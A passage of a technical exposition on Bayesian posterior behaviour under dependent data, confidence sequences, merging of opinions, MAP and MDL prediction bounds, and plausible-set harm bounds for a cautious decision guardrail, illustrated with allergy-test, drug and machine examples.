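With probability 1, the posterior probability of the truth also converges to a positive limit, although that limit can be very small. This follows from a theorem of Doob's, restated in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, that a nonnegative supermartingale converges with probability 1 to a finite limit. The inverse of the truth's posterior probability is such a supermartingale, and because its limit is finite, the posterior's limit is positive.

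### A test that a patient can take only once

Bengio and colleagues give an example showing that nobody can raise the floor by more than a trivial amount without further assumptions. In it, only the first observation distinguishes the two hypotheses. In a medical version, a patient who is in fact sensitive to a drug takes an allergy test that cannot be repeated. The test comes back clear with probability 0.05 if the patient is sensitive, and always comes back clear otherwise. All later observations are fair coin tosses under both hypotheses, like readings unrelated to the sensitivity.

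Suppose the true hypothesis, that the patient is sensitive, has a prior of 0.1. In 5 per cent of runs the test comes back clear, and the posterior of the truth drops to

0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.005/0.905 ≈ 0.0055

It then stays there, because later observations multiply both likelihoods by the same factors. The floor for δ = 0.05 is 0.005, only slightly lower. With a prior of 0.01 for the truth, the posterior after a clear test would be about 0.000505 and the floor 0.0005, so the gap would shrink from about 10 per cent of the floor to about 1 per cent.

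In the other 95 per cent of runs, the test reveals the sensitivity, and the posterior probability of the truth jumps to 1. The inverse posterior starts at 10 and moves to 181 with probability 0.05 or to 1 with probability 0.95. Its expected value is 9.05 + 0.95 = 10, as Lemma 4.1 requires. Ville's inequality allows a small chance of a large rise alongside a large chance of a fall.

After a clear test, MAP permanently selects the wrong hypothesis, whose posterior is about 0.9945. Even a prior of 0.9 on the truth would not prevent this, because a clear test would lower its posterior to about 0.31. The truth would need a prior of at least 1/1.05, or about 0.952, to avoid falling behind. With i.i.d. data the error would be temporary. If the doctor could repeat the test and the errors were independent, a sensitive patient would eventually test positive, which is impossible under the rival hypothesis.

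### Comparing each hypothesis with its own prior

Proposition 4.2 concerns a hypothesis that the decision maker cannot identify, but we can use it by applying the same check to every hypothesis. At each time, we form the set of hypotheses whose current posterior is more than δ times their own prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains the true hypothesis at all times. Statisticians call such a series of sets a confidence sequence. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, prove this result using the ratio of prior to posterior, and credit the foundations of confidence sequences to Robbins, Darling, Siegmund and Lai.

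By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the probability of the data averaged over the prior, divided by the probability of the data under the hypothesis being checked. In the framework of Ramdas and colleagues, this is the wealth of a gambler who bets against that hypothesis at the odds it implies. The gambler starts with one unit of money and divides it among all the hypotheses in proportion to their priors. If the hypothesis being checked is true, the odds are fair and the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units. Dropping a hypothesis at δ = 0.05 therefore means dropping it once the gambler betting against it has 20 units. According to Ramdas and colleagues, this method of spreading the bets appears in Ville's work of 1939 and in a 1970 paper by Robbins.

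Waudby-Smith and Ramdas apply the method to balls drawn from an urn without replacement, where each draw changes the odds of the next. In one example, the urn holds 650 green and 350 red balls. They compute 95 per cent confidence sequences for the two totals, and after 61 draws the ranges no longer overlap. Someone who only wants to know which colour is more common can stop then, even without having planned to stop there, and still be wrong at most 5 per cent of the time.

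This guarantee differs from that of a credible set, which contains a chosen share of the posterior, such as 95 per cent. Suppose the allergy test misses 30 per cent of sensitive patients instead of 5 per cent, and the prior for sensitivity is again 0.1. After a clear test, the posterior for sensitivity is 0.03/0.93, or about 0.032, so the smallest 95 per cent credible set excludes sensitivity. This is an error for 30 per cent of sensitive patients, but for only 3 per cent of all patients, because under the prior a tenth of patients are sensitive. The set built from the ratio includes sensitivity, because 0.032 is above 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Its error rate is at most 5 per cent within each group, whatever the share of each group.

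The prior affects the size of the set but not its error rate, as long as the statistician chooses the prior without looking at the data. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas find that a prior peaked at the truth gives the narrowest ranges, while a badly wrong one gives wider ranges that are still valid. They suggest a uniform prior for someone with no idea what the truth is. But a prior weight of zero is useless because it makes the ratio undefined.

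Their result also covers uncountable sets, with probability densities in place of weights. For a coin with an unknown probability of heads and a uniform prior, the prior density is 1 everywhere, and the 95 per cent set contains every value with a posterior density above 0.05. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, this set runs from about 0.345 to 0.655. The usual 95 per cent interval for a single look at the data is narrower, from about 0.40 to 0.60, because it does not allow for looking after every toss.

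### When convergence returns

The posterior can still converge when observations depend on the past. If the persistence hypothesis about rain is true, each day adds an average of about 0.061 nats to the log odds in its favor over the independence hypothesis. Starting from even odds, the expected log odds correspond to 20 to 1 after about 49 days.

*Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions for Noniid Observations* (Ghosal and van der Vaart, 2007) gives general conditions under which the posterior concentrates around the truth. The central condition is that for every hypothesis more than ε from the truth, there is a test (a rule for accepting or rejecting a hypothesis based on n observations) that separates the truth from that hypothesis and its close neighbours. The probability of rejecting the truth and the probability of accepting one of the false hypotheses must each be at most e^(−Knε²)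 for some constant K > 0. The set of hypotheses must also not be too large, and the prior must put enough weight near the truth. The rate of concentration depends on these last two conditions.

The one-off allergy test violates the condition on tests. Any rule that never wrongly diagnoses a sensitivity must take a clear result to mean no sensitivity, so it misses 5 per cent of sensitive patients however many later readings the doctor collects. The shrinking doses also violate the condition, because they provide only a finite total amount of information. Choi and Ramamoorthi show that in regression with a constant term and symmetric noise of unknown distribution, convergence returns for almost every hypothesis under the prior if infinitely many values of x lie above some positive number and infinitely many lie below the negative of that number. Doses cannot be negative, but x could also be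 a temperature or a voltage.

Convergence can be slower than in a model with a few parameters, where the typical error of an estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Ghosal and van der Vaart consider independent counts whose expected value is an unknown increasing function of a measured quantity. With a suitable prior, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), which is the best rate any method can guarantee. Halving the error then takes eight times as many observations instead of four.

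The theorem also covers Markov chains, in which the next observation depends on the past only through the present one. Suitable tests exist if, roughly, the chain can soon reach every region of its states from any starting point, with probabilities that don't depend too strongly on where it started. For the rate, Ghosal and van der Vaart also require the dependence between observations to fade fast enough as they get further apart. The rain chain satisfies both conditions. The correlation between neighbouring days is 0.35, and each further day of separation multiplies it by 0.35, so for days five apart it is about 0.005.

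If a chain can get stuck, however, the posterior can end up favouring a false hypothesis. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 0.2 on each day that it is working and then stays broken, while under a rival hypothesis the daily probability is 0.1. The record contains only one breakdown, and the days after it carry no information. If the two hypotheses start with equal probability, the rival ends up more probable whenever the machine survives its first six days, which happens with probability 0.8⁶, or about 0.26.

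In *Convergence rates of posterior distributions for observations without the iid structure*, Xing (2008) replaces the condition on tests with a weaker one that takes the prior into account. He argues that a model's complexity can affect the posterior only through the prior, so hypotheses with very little prior weight should count less than others. He also extends the result for Markov chains to chains that need not start in their long-run distribution or satisfy the same condition on fading dependence.

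All of these theorems restrict how the true hypothesis can generate the data, so a decision maker who relies on them has to check those restrictions for every hypothesis that might be true. The floor in Proposition 4.2 requires no such check and also holds when the decision maker's actions determine whether informative observations keep arriving.

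## Predicting with one hypothesis or with the average of all

In the example of the one-off allergy test, a clear result leaves the true hypothesis with a posterior of about 0.0055 forever. The doctor's predictions are still exactly right from then on, because all later readings are fair coin tosses under both hypotheses. Similarly, in the example of the shrinking doses, the data may favour the wrong value of β, but both values predict almost the same response once the doses are tiny.

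The most probable hypothesis may also keep changing. An example from Poland and Hutter (2005), *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, can be applied to a machine with a daily risk of a fault. Under the true hypothesis, the fault probabilities on successive days are 1/4, 1/4, 1/16, 1/16, 1/64, 1/64 and so on. Under a rival hypothesis, they are 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/32, 1/32 and so on. A day without a fault is therefore evidence for the true hypothesis on odd days and for the rival on even days. If the priors are about 0.426 for the true hypothesis and 0.574 for the rival, the most probable hypothesis changes after every fault-free day, and both posteriors approach one half. The probability of never seeing a fault is 0.47 under the true hypothesis. By day 10, the two fault probabilities are about 0.001 and 0.0005, so the next prediction hardly depends on which hypothesis is more probable.

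Poland and Hutter prove that the leading hypothesis eventually stops changing if, under every hypothesis, the observations are independent and each outcome's probability is always either zero or at least some fixed positive number. The machine violates the second requirement. They also construct a hypothesis with dependent tosses to compete with a fair coin, and show that with probability at least 3/4 the lead between the two never stops changing.

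### Merging of opinions

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two forecasters who start with different opinions and see the same data will come to agree about the future if P, one forecaster's probability distribution over infinite sequences, is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, the other's. This means that every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. An event can concern the whole sequence, such as "the faults eventually stop".

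The theorem uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts assign to the same event. If P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, the distance between P's and Q's forecasts of the entire future, given the data so far, converges to zero with probability 1 under P.

This is much stronger than agreement about the next observation. Suppose one forecaster gives an accident on day t a probability of 1/t, from day 2 onwards, and another considers accidents impossible. Their forecasts for the next day get closer over time, but the first forecaster is always certain that an accident will happen eventually, so the distance between their forecasts of the entire future stays at 1.

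A Bayesian with a countable set of hypotheses meets the condition whenever the true hypothesis h* has positive prior weight. Let M(A) be the probability of an event A averaged over all hypotheses with their prior weights. Since h* contributes one of the terms, M(A) is at least P(h*) · P(A | h*), so M(A) can be zero only if A has probability zero under h*. Hutter (2009) points out in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* that the forecasts of the posterior average therefore merge with the true ones. This holds even if the data are not i.i.d. and the hypotheses cannot be distinguished.

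QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem by following the likelihood ratio of the two forecasters. When one of them uses the true hypothesis and the other uses the average, this ratio is the posterior of the truth divided by its prior. Write wₜ for that posterior at time t and w∞ for its limit. The distance between the two forecasts is then

dₜ = E[ |w∞ − wₜ| ] / (2wₜ)

where E is the expected value under the average's own forecasts. The numerator is the amount by which the Bayesian still expects the posterior of the truth to move. It shrinks to zero because the posterior converges, and the denominator stays away from zero because the limit is positive. Before the allergy test, with a prior of 0.1, the expected movement is 0.171 and the distance is 0.171/0.2 = 0.855. After the test the posterior never moves again, so the distance is zero, even if the posterior has stopped at 0.0055.

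Without absolute continuity, forecasters may disagree forever. Miller and Sanchirico, in *The Role of Absolute Continuity*, consider one agent who is sure that a coin is fair and another who is sure that it lands heads slightly more often. Each regards the other's long-run share of heads as impossible. They could bet on every toss, with both expecting to gain. If their probabilities of heads were 0.5 and 0.6, for example, the first could pay the second 9 dollars on heads and receive 11 on tails, and each would expect to win a dollar per toss. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging.

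The condition also fails for a continuous prior over a coin's probability of heads. If the true value is 0.65, the long-run share of heads is certain to be 0.65, but the prior gives that exact value a probability of zero. The distance between the posterior's forecast of the entire future and the true forecast therefore stays at 1, although predictions of the next toss converge. QuantEcon simulates two agents with opposite priors, who initially give heads probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by about 0.011, while the distance between their forecasts of the entire future has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23.

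For i.i.d. data, prediction can succeed under weaker conditions than learning the truth requires, even when the set of hypotheses is uncountable. Walker shows that under Schwartz's condition, the prediction error of the posterior average converges to zero when averaged over time. He measures the error by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. The same condition does not ensure that the posterior concentrates near the truth in that distance.

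### The total error of the average

Merging does not imply any rate of convergence, but a simple bound limits the total error, over all time, of predictions of the next observation. The bound goes back to work by Ray Solomonoff in 1978. Here the error of a prediction is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution of the next observation z to the average's distribution m(z).

1. By Bayes' rule, observing z changes the log posterior of the truth by log [P(z | Dₜ, h*) / m(z)].
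2. The expected value of this change under the truth is exactly the error of the prediction.
3. Adding up all the steps, the total expected error equals the total expected rise in the log posterior of the truth.
4. The posterior starts at P(h*) and cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm can rise by at most log [1/P(h*)].

The total expected error is therefore at most log [1/P(h*)], no matter how many observations are made. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* derives the same bound by multiplying the ratios of the true and predicted probabilities. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) extends it from observations with finitely many possible values to observations with countably many.

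If the truth has a prior of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the bound is 20 × log 2, or about 13.9 nats. Halving the prior adds only 0.69 nats. Poland and Hutter note that the same bound holds for the sum of the squared differences between the true and predicted probabilities, since this sum never exceeds the divergence. The expected number of predictions that are wrong by more than 0.1 is therefore at most 13.9/0.1², or about 1,390.

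The average's total error can equal the bound. Hutter's example has one hypothesis for each binary string of a given length. With 20 digits and equal priors, the average gives each digit a probability of one half, so its error is log 2 on each of the 20 digits.

The bound doesn't limit how late an error can come. Suppose a machine is certain to break down on day 1,000 under the true hypothesis and never breaks down under a rival hypothesis, and both have a prior of one half. The average predicts the first 999 days perfectly and then gives the breakdown a probability of 0.5. The error on this one prediction is log 2, which equals the entire bound.

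### The total error of a single hypothesis

A forecaster may prefer to predict with only the most probable hypothesis, since averaging over a large set can take a lot of computation. Choosing the most probable hypothesis is equivalent to choosing by minimum description length (MDL), the principle that the best hypothesis gives the shortest description of itself and the data together. A hypothesis with prior weight w takes log₂(1/w) bits to describe (20 bits if w is 2⁻²⁰), and data with probability p under it take log₂(1/p) bits. The total is smallest when prior times likelihood is largest, which is true of the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability.

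Poland and Hutter prove that predictions from the most probable hypothesis also converge to the true probabilities for any countable set of hypotheses that contains the true one. They call this static prediction. Their dynamic version finds the most probable hypothesis again for each possible next observation. The value it assigns to an observation is the largest product of prior and likelihood for the record with that observation added, divided by the largest product for the present record. These values need not add up to one, so a forecaster may rescale them. The table gives the bounds, where w is the prior probability of the true hypothesis.

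| Method of prediction | Bound on total expected squared error | Value for w = 2⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | ln(1/w) | 13.9 |
| Dynamic, rescaled | 1/w + ln(1/w) | 1.05 million |
| Dynamic, not rescaled | 8/w | 8.4 million |
| Static (MAP) | 21/w | 22 million |

Poland and Hutter also prove a bound of 32/w for rescaled static predictions. Rescaling matters only if a hypothesis's probabilities for the possible next observations can sum to less than one, and in the complete probability models considered here they always sum to one. Hutter's 2009 paper states the bounds for absolute differences, but Poland and Hutter prove them for squared differences.

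The constants matter less than the change from ln(1/w) to 1/w. A pipe that leaks every day shows that this gap is real. Suppose there are 2²⁰ − 1 rival hypotheses, under which the leak stops for good on day 1, day 2 and so on, and that all the hypotheses, including the true one, have the same prior. Each day's leak eliminates one rival and leaves the others tied with the true hypothesis. If MAP resolves each tie by choosing the earliest remaining stopping day, it predicts every morning that the leak will stop that day, and is wrong 1,048,575 times in a row, over almost 2,900 years.

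The average assigns a probability of about one in a million to a stop on the first day, and its total error is 13.9 nats. The rescaled dynamic method assigns a probability of one half to a stop every day. Poland and Hutter calculate that its total squared error is half the number of rivals, which is about 524,000 here. They conclude that this error attains the 1/w bound up to a constant factor.

Even i.i.d. hypotheses can produce a total error of this order. In another of Poland and Hutter's examples, the true coin is fair and the N alternatives have heads probabilities of 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, each half as far from 0.5 as the last. With equal priors, the total expected squared error of MAP is at least (N − 4)/84, or about 11,900 for a million alternatives. But this total is spread over an enormous number of tosses, with the error after n tosses falling roughly as 1/n, which Poland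 and Hutter consider tolerable in practice. They report that for i.i.d. data the error always decays rapidly if the prior weights fall off fast enough. The leaking pipe example shows that dependent data require further assumptions.

Squared error also hides the danger that MAP will assign zero probability to a possible outcome. Suppose a coin is fair, the only rival hypothesis is that it always lands tails, and each hypothesis has a prior of one half. If the first toss lands tails, MAP selects the rival and gives heads on the next toss a probability of zero. The true probability is one half, so the Kullback-Leibler error is infinite, while the squared error is only 0.5. The average gives heads a probability of 1/6, which is too low but keeps the Kullback-Leibler error finite.

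### Why MAP forecasts still merge with the truth

MAP has a larger total error than the average, but it converges in the same sense. Hutter proved in 2009 that MAP's forecasts of the entire future converge to the true ones in total variation, with probability 1. The proof assumes only that the set of hypotheses is countable and contains the truth.

In the proof, Hutter takes the ratio of each alternative hypothesis's likelihood to that of the true hypothesis. If this ratio shrinks to zero, the alternative eventually stops being selected. If it has a positive limit, the alternative may be selected again and again, but Hutter extends the result of Blackwell and Dubins to show that its forecasts merge with the true ones on almost every sequence where the limit is positive. These two cases complete the proof when there are finitely many hypotheses.

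With infinitely many hypotheses, MAP might keep switching to new ones whose forecasts have not yet merged with those of the true hypothesis. To rule this out, Hutter treats all hypotheses beyond some point in the list as one averaged hypothesis. The probability that MAP selects from this group infinitely often is at most the group's total prior divided by the prior of the true hypothesis. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.1 and the group has a total prior of 0.001, the bound is 0.01. Starting the group far enough down the list makes the bound as small as desired.

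### Actions never taken

All these results concern observations that the decision maker actually later makes. Suppose a clinic has always used a standard drug and is now considering a new one. Two hypotheses agree that the standard drug harms 2 per cent of patients. The new drug harms 40 per cent under the true hypothesis, which has a prior of 0.1, and 1 per cent under the rival, which has a prior of 0.9.

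As long as the clinic gives only the standard drug, the posteriors stay at 0.1 and 0.9, and the clinic's predictions are perfect from the first patient. But for the new drug, the true probability of harm is 0.4, while MAP gives 0.01 and the posterior average gives 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.049.

Convergence theorems that allow for actions have the same limitation. Hutter applies his result to an agent that follows a fixed policy, a rule for choosing actions from past experience. MAP's estimate of the policy's future rewards converges to the true value, but he warns that following the policy with the highest estimated value is often unwise, because that policy does not explore properly. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* gives a bound of 21/w, for squared Hellinger distance, that holds for any sequence of inputs. If the inputs are treatments,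 the clinic can choose them in any order, but the bound covers only the treatments it gives. Hutter observes that an input appearing only finitely often has no effect in the limit, so the predictions for it may stay wrong.

Poland and Hutter also consider off-sequence predictions, their term for the probabilities of outcomes that could have occurred but did not. Their bounds cover these predictions, so when a patient recovers on the standard drug, the error in the predicted probability of harm still counts. The bounds do not cover what would have happened to the same patient on the new drug.

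The bound on the average's error applies to the new drug only once the clinic uses it. The expected error is 0.56 nats for the first patient and at most log 10, or about 2.3 nats, in total over all patients, so the clinic can expect no more than about four errors of that size. But each patient given the drug has a 0.4 probability of being harmed. A clinic that avoids the drug learns nothing about it, just as a bandit rule learns nothing about an arm it never tries.

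Before the clinic tries the new drug, the true hypothesis still has a posterior probability of 0.1, well above the floor of 0.005 for δ = 0.05. The posterior therefore still includes the possibility that the drug may be dangerous, but MAP leaves out the true hypothesis and the average gives it a weight of only 0.1. The plausible-set rule with α = 0.05 keeps both hypotheses and gives the new drug a harm probability of 0.4.

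## Bounding the probability of harm with dependent data

The product rule's guarantee no longer holds when observations depend on the past. In the example of the one-off allergy test, the posterior probability that the patient is sensitive is about 0.0055 after a clear result. Suppose the drug's probability of causing harm is 0.8 for sensitive patients and 0.01 for everyone else. Multiplying each hypothesis's posterior by its harm probability gives 0.0044 for sensitivity and 0.0099 for no sensitivity. The rule selects the hypothesis with the larger product, so it estimates the harm probability as 0.01. Later observations never change this, so the rule continues to understate the danger to a sensitive patient by a factor of 80.

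Two earlier results together give a bound that does hold. As before, w(h) is the current posterior of hypothesis h, f(h) is the harm probability of the proposed action under h, and h* is the true hypothesis. At all times,

f(h*) ≤ max over h of [w(h) · f(h)] / w(h*)

The decision maker doesn't know w(h*), but by Proposition 4.2 it never falls below δ · P(h*), with probability at least 1 − δ. Putting this floor in the denominator can only make the right-hand side larger. The result is Proposition 4.3 of Bengio and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

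f(h*) ≤ max over h of [w(h) · f(h)] / (δ · P(h*))

This bound is often useless. In the drug example, hypotheses A, B and C have posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and harm probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.8. If each hypothesis had a prior of 1/3 and δ is 0.05, the floor is 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. The largest product of posterior and harm probability is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the bound is 0.08/0.0167, or about 4.8. Because this is above 1, it gives the doctor no information.

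More data tightens the bound only up to a point. If A is true and its posterior approaches 1, the largest product approaches 0.01 and the bound approaches 0.6, which is sixty times the true probability of harm. The factor 1/(δ · P(h*)) does not shrink as data accumulates, so a doctor with a threshold of 0.1 would refuse the drug forever. If the true hypothesis had a prior of one in a million, the factor would be 20 million.

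### Building the plausible set

The plausible-set rule avoids this factor because it uses the posterior only to decide which hypotheses to consult, and then takes their harm probabilities as they are. For a cut-off α, the set can be built as follows:

1. Rank the hypotheses by posterior, highest first.
2. Go down the ranking, adding each hypothesis's posterior to a running total.
3. Divide the hypothesis's posterior by the running total. If the result is at least α, keep the hypothesis and go on to the next.
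4. If the result is below α, stop.

Stopping early misses no qualifying hypotheses, because the shares only shrink down the ranking. The division also cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the algorithm can use prior times likelihood without summing over all the hypotheses. It still has to find the top-ranked hypotheses, and Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

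The set is finite for any α above 0, even if there are infinitely many hypotheses. Write Sₙ for the running total after n hypotheses. If the nth hypothesis stays, its posterior is at least α · Sₙ, so the total before it was at most (1 − α) · Sₙ. Each new member therefore multiplies the running total by at least 1/(1 − α). If the top hypothesis has posterior w₁ and the set has N members, then for α below 1

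w₁ · [1/(1 − α)]^(N−1) ≤ S_N ≤ 1

The left-hand side would exceed 1 if N were too large. Solving for N gives

N ≤ 1 + log(1/w₁) / log[1/(1 − α)]

With w₁ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the set has at most 230 members.

Bengio and colleagues use this inequality to show that the set is finite, but a simpler argument often gives a smaller upper bound on its size. If the hypotheses are ranked from highest to lowest posterior, the nth holds at most 1/n of the combined posterior of the first n. It can stay in the set only if 1/n is at least α, so the set has at most 1/α members. When α = 0.01, the limit is 100 members for any posterior.

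*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses a different set for a cautious agent that learns from rewards. The agent adds hypotheses in descending order of posterior probability until their total exceeds a fixed threshold β, such as 0.95. This set can be far larger than the plausible set. Suppose one hypothesis has a posterior of 0.5 and a million others share the rest equally. At β = 0.999 the agent's set contains about 998,000 hypotheses, while the plausible set at α = 0.001 contains only one. The guarantee only requires a set to include every hypothesis with a posterior of at least 0.001, and both sets do.

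### Why the highest estimate in the set is a bound

Proposition 4.4 of Bengio and colleagues says that if α is below δ · P(h*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the plausible set contains the true hypothesis at all times. The proof has three steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth is never below δ · P(h*), so it is always above α.
2. The running total never exceeds 1, so dividing the posterior by it cannot make the result smaller than the posterior itself.
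3. The result for the true hypothesis is therefore always above α, and the algorithm keeps it.

The proof printed in the paper considers a single time t. The conclusion covers all times because the floor in line 1 does.

Proposition 4.5, the harm bound, follows immediately. Whenever the true hypothesis is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true one. So with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

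f(h*) ≤ max over h in the plausible set of f(h)

The probability of failure doesn't grow with the number of actions, because the guarantee fails only if the true hypothesis drops out of the set, and this doesn't depend on the proposed action. A guardrail can therefore check a thousand proposals a day with the same δ as for a single proposal.

In the allergy example, sensitivity has a prior of 0.1, so for δ = 0.05 the cut-off must be below 0.005. At α = 0.0049, the plausible set still includes sensitivity after a clear test, and the estimated probability of harm from the drug is 0.8. The bound in Proposition 4.3 would be 1.99. The plausible-set rule protects the sensitive patient, but because the guarantee limits only underestimates of harm, the rule can also refuse the drug to every other patient with a clear test, and these patients outnumber sensitive ones with the same result by 180 to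 one.

With hypotheses A, B and C and equal priors, a cut-off of 0.016 is low enough for δ = 0.05. When the posteriors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, all three hypotheses stay in the set and the estimate is 0.8 instead of 4.8. If further data move the posteriors to 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, B's posterior divided by the running total is about 0.0151. This is below the cut-off, so the algorithm stops at B and keeps only A. The estimate drops to 0.01, while the bound in Proposition 4.3 is still 0.59.

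The same proof works for the simpler set of all hypotheses with a posterior of at least α. This set is never larger than the plausible set, so its bound is at least as tight. But unlike the plausible set, it can be empty, for example at the start if every prior is below α, and then it gives no estimate.

### Choosing the cut-off

The plausible set comes from work on imitation learning. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves that, for any α, the probability that the true hypothesis h* ever leaves the set is at most α/P(h*), where P(h*) is its prior. Proposition 4.4 is a variant of this theorem, but the original shows more clearly what happens if α is too high. At α = 0.01, a true hypothesis with a prior of 0.5 leaves with probability at most 0.02, and one with a prior of 0.1 leaves with probability at most 0.1. If the prior is 0.01 or less, the bound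 is at least 1, so it provides no guarantee.

The decision maker has to put a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis without knowing which one it is. With a finite number K of hypotheses and equal priors, the limit is 1/K. In other cases it has to be assumed. For example, if priors depend on description length, as in MDL, and the truth is assumed to take at most 20 bits to describe, the limit is 2⁻²⁰, which for δ = 0.05 gives an α of about 0.00000005. But description length depends on the language used, and Cohen and colleagues point out that there are no clear criteria for choosing one. They suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude below the estimated prior of the truth, but say they have no general guidance on estimating that prior.

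A very low α doesn't always stop the decision maker from acting. Cohen and colleagues simulate a program that learns to choose restaurants for a travel agency's clients by watching an employee. About half a million hypotheses describe how she chooses, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. If the hypotheses have equal priors, the probability that the true one ever leaves the set is below one in 100 million. The program makes each possible recommendation with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives it, and asks the employee with the remaining probability. Clients quit if it becomes clear that the recommendations don't match their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the program asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. The data can quickly rule out most of the hypotheses in this simulation because they make different predictions about the clients' restaurants.

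Learning for a while before acting can also allow a higher α. The posterior at the end of this period becomes the new prior, and it may give the true hypothesis much more weight. Suppose there are 1,024 equally probable hypotheses and each observation rules out half of those that remain. After eight observations, the true hypothesis has a weight of 1/4, and the highest α allowed for δ = 0.05 rises from about 0.00005 to 0.0125. Cohen and colleagues make this argument informally and give a case where it fails. If many hypotheses nearly agree with the true one and each observation rules out only one, the weight of the true hypothesis hardly rises. With noisy observations, its weight can even fall during the learning period, and the decision maker would not know.

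### A set that needs no estimate of the prior

An alternative set, based on the confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, drops a hypothesis once its posterior falls to δ times its prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm probability in this set is also a valid bound at all times. The decision maker does not need to know the prior probability of the true hypothesis to use this bound.

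In *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, Pace and Salvan (2020) tested sets of this kind on samples that grew from 10 to 4,000 observations. Ordinary 95 per cent confidence intervals for the mean of a normal distribution missed the true value at some point in 54 per cent of 10,000 simulated sequences. The sets based on the prior missed it in less than 4 per cent of sequences for each of six priors.

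However, such a set contains too many hypotheses to serve as the basis for a guardrail. Before any data arrive, every posterior equals its prior, so the set contains every hypothesis, even if there are infinitely many. The set may still be too large after data arrive. Suppose one hypothesis has a prior of 0.5 and another has a prior of one in a million. Both make the same predictions about everything observed so far, but only the second predicts that an untried treatment is certain to kill. Their likelihoods are equal, so both posteriors change by the same factor. If the first hypothesis reaches a posterior close to 1, the second reaches about two in a million. That is double its prior, so it stays in the set, and the estimated probability of harm from the untried treatment is 1. If there is a hypothesis like the second for every untried treatment, the guardrail blocks all of these treatments.

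The plausible set with α = 0.01 excludes the alarmist copy. If the copy is true, the rule gives no protection, because the copy's prior is far below α. The observations so far do not distinguish the two hypotheses, so the low prior is the only reason to exclude the copy. By setting the lower limit on the prior of the truth, the decision maker therefore chooses how improbable a danger must be to be left out of the guardrail.

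A decision maker who assumes that the truth has a prior of at least p can combine the two approaches by discarding all hypotheses with lower priors and keeping each of the others only while its posterior is at least δ times its prior. At most 1/p hypotheses need to be compared, and the truth stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. This set is never larger than the plausible set with α = δ · p. For p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the combined rule drops a hypothesis with a prior of 0.5 once its posterior falls below 0.025, whereas the plausible set keeps any hypothesis with a posterior of at least 0.005. Like the set with a fixed posterior cut-off, the combined set can be empty.

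### Two meanings of "with probability 1 − δ"

In Propositions 4.3 to 4.5, the true hypothesis is fixed and the data are random. "With probability 0.95" means that if the true hypothesis generated many data sequences, the bound would hold at every step in at least 95 per cent of them.

A Bayesian can also use the phrase with the data fixed and the hypothesis uncertain. In the drug example, the claim that the harm probability is at most 0.05 has a posterior probability of 0.9, because it is true under A and B, which have a combined posterior of 0.9. As with the earlier credible sets, this figure doesn't limit how often the doctor would be wrong if C is true. In *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025) argue that the Bayesian reading is defensible only if the truth is a random draw from the prior.

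*Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (Leung and Paré, 2025) proves a lower bound on the posterior probability that a machine stays safe. The method uses a control barrier function, which assigns each state of the machine a number that is zero or higher where the machine is safe. The controller changes each command as little as it can while preventing the number from falling below zero. If the laws of motion are uncertain, the controller enforces this condition for every model in a set with posterior probability of at least 1 − η, where η is the permitted posterior probability of failure. The machine stays safe under each of those models, so the posterior probability that it stays safe is at least 1 − η.

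Leung and Paré simulate a controller that learns the behaviour of a mass on a spring from 20 noisy measurements. They repeat the training many times with new noise but the same spring, so the trials show how often the controller fails under one true model. The theorem does not bound this rate. In the simulations, it rose with the permitted posterior probability of failure and fell when the controller had more measurements to learn from.

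Conversely, a guarantee under the true hypothesis may leave the decision maker with little posterior confidence in the bound. In the example with one hypothesis at 0.5 and a million others sharing the rest, Proposition 4.5 still applies if the true hypothesis has a large enough prior, but the plausible set at α = 0.001 has only half the posterior probability. The set built by comparing each hypothesis with its own prior satisfies both kinds of guarantee, because the hypotheses excluded from it have a combined posterior of at most δ, as Pace and Salvan show.

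A guarantee under the true hypothesis also does not ensure that the bound holds for any particular set of data. Suppose the allergy test misses 4 per cent of sensitive patients instead of 5. After a clear test, the posterior for sensitivity is 0.004/0.904, or about 0.0044, which is below the cut-off of 0.0049. The plausible-set rule then gives 0.01 for every patient with a clear test, which is wrong for those who are sensitive. The guarantee still holds because only 4 per cent of sensitive patients get a clear test.

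### Harm that occurs and harm that is recorded

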